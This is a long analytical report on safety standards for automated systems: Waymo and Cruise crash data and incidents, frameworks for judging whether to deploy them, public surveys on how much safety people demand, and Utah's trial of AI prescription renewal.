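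Other researchers have compared Waymo with human ride-hailing drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used crash and mileage data for Uber drivers in San Francisco, along with other estimates for human ride-hailing, and found that Waymo had a lower crash rate. Ride-hailing drivers make similar trips on similar streets to Waymo's, but public data on them cover few kinds of crash.

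Insurance claims do not depend on police records. Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

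The second comparison helps separate the effect of the driver from that of the car. The percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average, so better vehicles explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Liability claims also depend on who is at fault. Someone who drives into the back of a stationary robotaxi usually has no claim against its owner. The Swiss Re results are therefore closer to a measure of the harm Waymo's cars are responsible for, whereas a positive risk balance counts all harm. An earlier Swiss Re study found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles.

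### Cars with nobody inside

A robotaxi on its way to a customer may be empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

Jang estimated how much empty cars lower the share of crashes that cause injuries across driverless fleets. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of robotaxi crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied robotaxis, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is approximate because trips with passengers may differ in other ways, such as speed.

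Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because the airbag reduction would be smaller if injuries were low only because the cars were empty. But it doesn't settle whether empty miles should count. If half of Waymo's miles were empty and only miles with passengers counted, its injury rate would double, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 64%.

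Miles driven without a passenger belong in the total if the aim is to compare two drivers over the same distance. A city that wants to know how many people get hurt per trip should count trips instead of miles, because a Waymo car drives extra miles to pick up passengers that a private car does not need to drive.

Extra driving could in principle cancel the benefit. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% for that to happen, but this understates its case. At the published rates, its cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

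### One company on city streets

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance and because severe crashes are rare. Critics also want more independent evaluation. The IIHS study partly provides this, although Teoh and Kidd had written the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers, and Waymo supplied the mileage. Waymo also publishes its crash identifiers and mileage by location, so others can repeat its calculations.

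Neither study covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas happened. Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a comparison. Speeds may also differ on other roads. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study but 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower roads.

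Deaths remain too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers in those areas would be expected to have only 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the human rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271.3 million miles, about six fatal crashes would be expected at the human rate. At half that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about three, which is not few enough to rule out the human rate.

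Waymo therefore includes deaths among serious injuries and does not report them separately. It also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People created the dangers in these simulations, so the results cannot show how often the system would make a fatal mistake of its own.

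The results do not carry over to other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Zoox had 10 reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is good or bad without knowing how far its cars drove. Jang's method needs no mileage, but it compares only the kinds of crashes, so a company could have the same mix as human drivers and still have ten times as many crashes.

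IIHS wants better federal data before robotaxis expand much further, and its researchers ask for mandatory mileage reports by month and location. Until those reports are mandatory, no federal rule would stop Waymo from withholding its mileage after a year of poor crash results.

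## Cruise, Waymo and harms that a net figure misses

In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies opened investigations into how Waymo's cars behave around schools and school buses, despite the company's low crash rate. In 2023, California took the cars of its rival, Cruise, off the road after a single crash. None of these decisions depended on whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

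### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in San Francisco. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over, then tried to pull over with the person still underneath. According to Carscoops' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits After Robotaxi Ran Over And Dragged Pedestrian*, the car travelled 20 feet and reached 7 mph.

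Although pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, Koopman and Widen explain that the software had lost track of the pedestrian, and the car moved off without anyone checking where the injured person was.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The footage they saw ended after the hard braking, and the DMV says Cruise did not tell them about the pullover. A Cruise spokesperson said the company had shared its material proactively and swiftly. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run a driverless service (California DMV, *Order of Suspension*, 2023) and, in a second order, its driverless testing. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reported that the DMV had found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its robotaxis across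 the country. Welch's *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) reported that a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that executives had been adversarial with regulators, and that General Motors blamed poor leadership.

Cruise could not have answered either complaint by showing a good crash rate. A simple count includes one injury crash whether or not the car drags the victim afterwards. Even a measure that accounted for severity would barely change, because pedestrians rarely end up under a car. But the DMV had reason to fear that any Cruise car would do the same thing in the same situation.

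The complaint about disclosure is more serious for anyone who relies on averages. Researchers calculate robotaxi crash rates largely from the companies' own reports, so a regulator who cannot trust a company's account of one crash has little reason to trust the company's crash totals.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its stop signals on. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

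Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, and afterwards a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes register that it was blocking the bus and drive on. This was a correlated failure, in which the same fault appears at once in many copies of one system. Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

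The Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses, including once while a student was still in the road. Five of these came after Waymo told the district that an update would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused the district's request, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), but it filed a recall in December. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

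One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue binding rules, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

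In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

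When Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief cited 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, according to The Robot Report. The illegal passes don't affect that average because no car hit anyone. A forecast of expected harm should include them, since each one carries a small chance of killing a child, but a record of past crashes won't reflect that risk until a child is hurt.

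The company also said that its updated software did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, made a rough estimate that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. Resolving the disagreement would require data on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter, and what share they pass illegally.

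NHTSA did not need that count to act. In the recall report, Waymo described the danger as an increased risk of collision "relative to remaining stationary". The baseline for a recall is therefore the same car without the fault, so the fault would be unacceptable even if human drivers were far worse.

### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was travelling empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

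The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both numbers are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. The NTSB has confirmed that the car was traveling at 17 mph before it slowed, but has not published an impact speed.

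Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the school traffic. Waymo's model cannot test this, because its simulated human starts with the robotaxi's speed and position. The model compares only how well the two react once the child appears.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters. Over a given distance, constant braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount:

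17² − 6² = 253

√253 ≈ 16 mph

A Waymo car travelling below about 16 mph, just above the limit in the zone it had left, would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. An attentive human brakes later, and would have needed to be driving below about 13 mph to do better than the Waymo car did. The comparison therefore depends on whether a careful person would drive that slowly past a queue of parents dropping off children. Many careful people would, though probably not all.

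NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency will also examine whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits around schools.

A good average safety record would be more useful here than in the Cruise case. Even an excellent driver may hit a child who runs out from behind an SUV, so one crash is weak evidence of a bad driver. But the average would have to be specific to streets near schools at these times of day. Waymo's citywide pedestrian figures combine those streets with quiet streets at midday, where 17 mph may be cautious enough.

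### Koopman and Widen's conditions

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that an automated car has to meet six conditions at once:

1. It has a positive risk balance against human drivers in comparable conditions, with comparable safety equipment.
2. It does not transfer risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it drives defensively when others make mistakes.
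4. Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards.
5. Each of its dangerous behaviors is acceptable when judged separately, so that no pocket of concentrated risk remains.
6. Its maker deals with ethical and equity concerns, such as who bears the risks of testing and who takes the blame for a crash.

The requirement for comparable equipment addresses what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer, and the computer driver then makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car may still be safer than the average human-driven car, which is older, even though it would be safer still with a person driving. They cite an analysis of a supervised automation feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

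Standards matter most before launch, because a new company has no long crash record and regulators have to judge whether its forecast is believable. Koopman and Widen point out that American law does not require carmakers to follow their own industry's safety standards, although other industries with life-critical technology generally have to follow theirs.

The equity condition includes harms that crash data do not record. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. None of these incidents was definitively shown to have injured anyone, but a stalled car that delays a fire engine may harm someone who is at home rather than on the road. The 11 incidents do not prove that robotaxis were more likely to interfere in the Tenderloin, since the district also has an unusually large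 number of emergencies.

In a later essay, Koopman calls concentrated pockets of risk "hot spots" and explains why a car must meet all the conditions at once. The essay uses the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means setting a minimum for each requirement instead of maximizing one score. Under this approach, a car that runs red lights is unacceptable even if it reduces passenger deaths. Once a car meets every minimum, Koopman sees no reason to delay it until it is perfect.

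In Koopman's main hypothetical, every car in America is automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. The example shows that a total can hide something terrible, but not that banning the cars would be right, because 30,000 more people would die each year if human drivers returned. A regulator would first order the manufacturer to make the cars stop at red lights. Whether to ban them becomes a hard choice only if nobody can fix them or keep them away from schools.

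Much of the argument also concerns what the public will accept. Koopman told a reader who wanted the approach that saves the most lives that people will compare robotaxis with humans incident by incident because society will demand it, even if this is not best in purely utilitarian terms. That may be a good prediction, but the public can be wrong. A better reason to look for hot spots is that they often have a cause engineers can remove, as in the school-bus case, and engineers can't tell from an average where to look for it.

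### A good average and a negligent act

Negligence means failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically negligent. If the violation causes an injury, the driver's past record does not change that finding. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". A good history does not affect guilt, though it may reduce the penalty.

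They would apply the same rules to a computer driver and hold the manufacturer responsible, though American law has not settled who is. Under their proposal, if a Waymo car had hit a child while illegally passing a school bus, the company could not have defended itself with its low crash rate. The Santa Monica case would be harder, because 17 mph was under the limit there and a court would have to decide what ordinary prudence required.

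The Cruise case also involves shared fault. The driver who first hit the pedestrian bears much of the blame for the collision, but the Cruise car pulled over on its own. Koopman and Widen warn companies against leaving a crash out of their safety figures just because someone else was mostly at fault. They want autonomous vehicles to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer total crashes than human drivers.

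This argument is convincing about liability but weaker as a case against deployment. A surgeon whom a court orders to pay compensation for one negligent operation may still be the best in the hospital. Courts also do not require human drivers to be almost free of negligence before they may drive. Holding manufacturers liable gives injured people a remedy and companies a reason to fix their software, while the cars stay on the road.

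Repeated offences are different, because human drivers can lose their licences for them. Koopman suggests something like a points system for automated vehicles, which could force a company to suspend operations or avoid certain conditions. It would have to allow for the size of the fleet. Waymo's cars have averaged at least 12 million miles a month since the start of 2025, about as much as 11,000 people each driving 13,000 miles a year. Twenty-four violations that would be outrageous for one person might be unremarkable across 11,000. But all the cars share their software, so a fault that survives a repair can recur anywhere in the fleet.

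### Has Waymo shifted risk onto pedestrians?

The published figures suggest that it has not. In Waymo's comparisons by crash type, its vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 81% fewer with motorcyclists.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. If the human baseline is right, their 95% confidence intervals run from 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists. Pedestrian crashes also make up about 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 9% of human drivers'. Pedestrians have therefore gained proportionately more than other road users, the reverse of the risk transfer that Koopman and Widen fear.

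But Waymo had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians, so dividing them by age, disability or location would leave very few in each group. If human drivers would have injured one child outside a school over the same miles, one such crash by Waymo would be compatible with a risk well below the human level or several times above it. The figures rule out a general transfer of risk to people on foot, but not an increase for children near schools.

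Checking every possible group would produce false alarms. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups. If a regulator tests each group separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, at least one group will wrongly appear to be worse off about 64% of the time. Regulators therefore need to choose the groups in advance and look for a physical reason why a group might be at risk, such as poor detection of wheelchairs.

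### Which conditions should stop deployment?

Keeping a safer system off the road also injures people. At Waymo's published rates, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A regulator might ground the whole fleet for a month to correct a fault that has hurt nobody. If people drove all 12 million of the fleet's monthly miles instead, there would be about 37 extra injury crashes. Robotaxis drive many miles empty, so people might drive only half as many miles, which would lower the estimate to about 15.

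This reply depends on a company having a record like Waymo's, which a separate IIHS analysis supported. Cruise did not have one in 2023. Koopman and Widen estimated that each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles by then. At the American rate they give, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause, on average, about 0.04 deaths over three million miles, so nobody could tell whether suspending Cruise led to more deaths or fewer.

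A negative overall balance should stop deployment, since the cars would do more harm than the drivers they replace. Dishonesty about safety should also stop it, because regulators cannot check any of the other conditions without reliable information. Cruise's dishonesty justified its suspension, even if its cars were on average safer than human drivers.

A clear and lasting increase in risk to an identifiable group should also be grounds for a veto if the manufacturer cannot remove it, because the German commission's vaccination argument no longer works for people in that group. Many people may die as a result of the veto, as in Koopman's imaginary America, and a regulator who imposes it should state how many deaths are expected. The regulator could first try excluding the streets or hours in which the group is at risk.

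Standards deserve the most weight when a company has no record. A newcomer that ignores them should not get a licence based on its own forecast, but it would make little sense to ground a fleet with a good safety record over hundreds of millions of miles because it lacks a certificate. Most equity concerns call for changes in where companies test and what they disclose, while the remedy for a single negligent act is compensation and repair.

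Pockets of risk should normally lead to repair as well, with limits on the cars until the repair works. But even a small limit can cause harm. If Austin's requested pause had moved 100,000 miles from Waymo to human drivers, it would have led to about 0.3 extra injury crashes, including 0.02 serious ones. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ends with a car hitting a child, the 24 passes would lead to 0.024 such crashes, so the pause might have prevented no more serious harm than it caused.

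Waymo had less disruptive options. Koopman notes that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. Rerouting a few trips would have added little risk and protected children while engineers found out why their first repair had failed.

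## Experiments on how much safer people want machines to be

Even if a regulator licenses an automated car that is slightly safer than human drivers, people can refuse to ride in it. In surveys and experiments, most people want a much larger safety advantage before they would accept one.

### The risk people tolerate

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and compared their answers about human-driven and self-driving cars. The survey expressed risk as deaths per kilometer or per head of population. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), respondents could say that they would never accept a given risk, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept, or fully accept it.

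For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve relating risk to the share of people who accepted it. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. ASIS International's *Risks of the new ride* calculates that if the world has 17.4 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, the tolerable figure is about three to five. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of today's, or roughly 0.17 deaths per 100,000.

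In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, one of the researchers called the results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. The exact multiple could easily differ in another country.

### Safer than average, but not safer than me

People may make these demands because they compare the car with themselves. In a study by Ola Svenson, cited in *The hazards of perception*, 70% to 90% of drivers rated their driving as better and less risky than the average driver's. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found the same tendency in an online sample of American drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they considered themselves before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

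*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants in total, on how safe people want self-driving cars to be. In the first, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median estimate was 66%. They also gave the minimum level of safety they would accept for a ride with Uber or Lyft. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and people who rated their own driving as safer required a safer car.

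A self-driving car that avoids 30% of the accidents average drivers have would save many lives if people used it. But The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains that most consumers would not be interested, because they think they drive better than it does. Someone who believes they avoid 66% of accidents expects to have 34 for every 100 that an average driver has. The car has 70, so it looks to them about twice as dangerous as driving themselves.

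Shariff and colleagues also found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. In their third study, 1,925 online workers on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

The same study casts doubt on the first explanation. The researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants put themselves at the 61st percentile of safety on average, compared with the 73rd for everyone else. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly differed from the other group's. If people wanted very safe machines mainly because they thought they drove so well, those demands should have been lower too. The link in the first study may come partly from people who choose high numbers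 for any question about safety.

### When a confident driver is right

Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few very bad ones pull the average down. Suppose ten people drive the same distance, and nine have 5 crashes per 10 million miles while the tenth has 55. The average is 10, so the nine are right to think they are twice as safe as average. A machine 10% safer than average would have 9 crashes per 10 million miles, so each of the nine would have 80% more crashes after switching to it.

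Real roads are less extreme, but sober American drivers already have a lower death rate than such a machine would. A median answer of 66% therefore doesn't prove that people overrate themselves.

Percentile rankings are better evidence that drivers overrate themselves, because only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. When Shariff and colleagues asked 896 Americans to rank their own safety as drivers, the median answer was the 76th percentile. At least half of them placed themselves in roughly the safest quarter, so many must have been wrong.

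Experience does little to correct them. *Driving Into the Future* describes humans as arguably excellent at avoiding collisions once researchers count all the driving without a crash. At the American rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have a police-reported crash about once every 23 years. About 65% of exactly average drivers would go ten years without one, and many would probably conclude that they were unusually good.

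Gaskell's *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Harvard study in which about 77% of participants rated themselves better drivers than automated vehicles, and people preferred more automation for others than for themselves. That position is consistent, because even a driver who really is better than the machine has no safety reason to keep it from worse drivers. It is harder to defend the drivers in Nees's study who wanted to keep automated cars off public roads until the cars were safer than they believed themselves to be.

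### The British workshops

In workshops that the British government commissioned, many non-drivers also thought the average driver was too low a standard for a machine. Their view cannot come from thinking that they drive better than the machine does. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three for drivers and three for non-drivers. Participants looked at casualty figures, questioned an expert and discussed the careful and competent driver, the benchmark in British law.

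Before the workshops, 37.9% of participants thought careful and competent driving was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards 72.6% did, mostly because the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. But the organizers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. Some participants thought the term should describe the top 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers already met the standard.

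Participants objected to the average driver as a standard mainly because they thought a machine should not repeat human errors. Some said they would also expect automation to outperform people in surgery. One non-driver argued that society lets people go on driving after an accident and should give automated cars "that same chance". But when the organizers described crashes, participants rarely accepted any excuse, and they said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crashes. This is close to demanding perfection, which no standard based on human drivers provides.

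When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 people chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world outcomes and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. A company that publishes a good risk balance may therefore persuade few people unless someone independent has checked it. But the groups were small, and the organizers did not select them to represent the country.

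### What people accept and what they ought to accept

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in Britain about whether they would use an automated car themselves.

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
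| Much safer | About 75% |

People seem to accept a much smaller safety advantage when the question is about the whole country. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that support for widespread adoption rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars reduced serious injuries and deaths by 5%. So a modest positive risk balance could win majority support as a licensing rule even if many of its supporters would not ride in the cars themselves.

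Neither figure shows what people ought to accept. People may refuse to ride for any reason they like, but a licensing decision also affects everyone else on the road. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working but a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first. If everyone without protection fell ill, and both kinds of harm were equally bad, 200 people in 10,000 would come to harm with the first vaccine and 101 with the second.

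Psychologists call this betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people hurts them. It may explain some of the anger at robotaxi crashes, but it is a poor reason for a government to buy the first vaccine for everyone. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies promote convenience rather than safety, partly because grand safety promises make each crash feel like a betrayal.

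Some of the extra caution about machines is reasonable. Researchers can tell survey respondents to assume a car is 50% safer, but a real passenger has to rely on an uncertain estimate. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. Both are good reasons to ask for strong evidence and a margin for error, but they do not justify a particular multiple such as five.

### Aviation and Vision Zero

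A separate objection is that human driving is too dangerous to be the standard. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, compares using it as one to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Conner prefers the example of commercial aviation, which is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile and requires independent certification before a system carries passengers. The long-term goal is Vision Zero, the elimination of traffic deaths.

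For now, the group Families for Safe Streets proposes the Gain & Guard Rule, which would require automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any single operational design domain. The second condition would stop a company from using a good record on motorways to make up for a bad one in the rain. It would not necessarily protect pedestrians, since a car could injure more of them than human drivers do and still be safer overall in every domain.

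Filip, Capua and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, also want cars to approach the safety of trains and planes. They cite British figures from 1998–99 of about 30 passenger deaths per billion hours for both. At an average of 30 mph, the American road death rate would be about 330 per billion hours, so cars would need about 91% fewer deaths per hour to match planes. Matching Conner's per-mile figure would take a 99.9% reduction, because planes travel much farther in an hour. "As safe as flying" therefore depends on how exposure is measured just as much as "safer than a human driver" does.

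Filip and colleagues use the Tianjin survey to support their target. But people who hope for a hundredfold improvement might still accept a smaller one, and their hope does not show that they should refuse it.

The road record can also support the case against a strict standard. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving "a mass-casualty system we have normalized", citing 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, but uses this to defend driverless cars against their critics. If human driving is intolerable, a strict standard that keeps people at the wheel prolongs the harm, as in RAND's simulations of delay. If driverless cars had to be ten times safer than human drivers, Waymo's would pass on serious injuries alone but fail on all injury crashes, since human drivers have only 5.6 times as many of those. At the published rates, human drivers would have had about 841 more injury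 crashes than Waymo's cars over the same miles.

A stricter safety requirement can still save lives if it makes companies improve their cars faster. Suppose cars twice as safe as human drivers could take over driving that now causes 4,000 deaths a year. Waiting a year for cars ten times as safe as human drivers would lead to 2,000 more deaths, but those cars would then save 1,600 more lives a year than the early ones. Waiting would save lives overall only if the early cars would otherwise have taken more than two and a quarter years to become ten times as safe.

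A low safety standard does little good if few people will ride in the cars that meet it. In the first American study, 11% of people were willing to ride in cars 10% safer than average. If such cars drove only 11% of all miles, they would prevent about 440 of 40,000 deaths a year.

Pointing to bad human driving may not make people more accepting of AI driving. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analyzed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Respondents rated local problems such as speeding and phone use, and said whether AI would drive someone better or worse than a human would. Among people with similar attitudes to AI in general, those who saw more serious problems rated AI driving slightly higher. But they also tended to be warier of AI in general, which lowered their rating of its driving.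 On a four-point scale, the two effects were +0.037 and −0.025 per unit of concern, and their total was too small to distinguish from zero.

The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that dangerous roads make people wary of AI. Rafe and Das also found that a fairly weak unmeasured factor could explain the negative effect.

### Imaginary cars and real ones

Most of these studies asked people to imagine a car and accept a stated level of safety. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real consumers may behave quite differently, and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed once in the car. In a British trial, the share of participants who believed self-driving cars were safe rose from 68.3% to 83.6%, according to DG Cities' *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?* But these participants had agreed to take part, and most were favorable before the trial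 began.

Robotaxi passengers make a real choice, and Waymo's rides in California reached a record in 2026. These rides do not refute the surveys, because Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is already larger than the four-to-fivefold improvement that people in Tianjin wanted, although they were judging the risk of death. Passengers may also choose a robotaxi for its price or privacy without knowing its crash rate. Stronger evidence would come from a city where people could choose a car only 10% safer than the average driver. Even there, passenger numbers would leave out the views of pedestrians, who have to share the street with the cars.

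## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewal

In January 2026, Utah began letting residents renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot made by Doctronic. The chatbot does one task that the law otherwise reserves for licensed people. Renewing a prescription is much simpler than driving, but data on how safely people do it are harder to find. Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers using police reports and official mileage, but nobody systematically counts how often a doctor's renewal injures a patient.

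### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the trial. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and vitamin E, and excludes controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the barbiturate butalbital, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

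Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national network of pharmacy records for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to review the case.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

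1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later lengthened the first phase, and each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next phase. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of allergy pills are no evidence that blood thinners will be renewed safely.

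The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

### Who is liable and what would end the trial

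Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring the system and must protect the state from claims. Injured patients keep their right to sue. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but the licensing division has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber.

Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now requires companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said courts have not yet worked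 out how liability applies to medical AI, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

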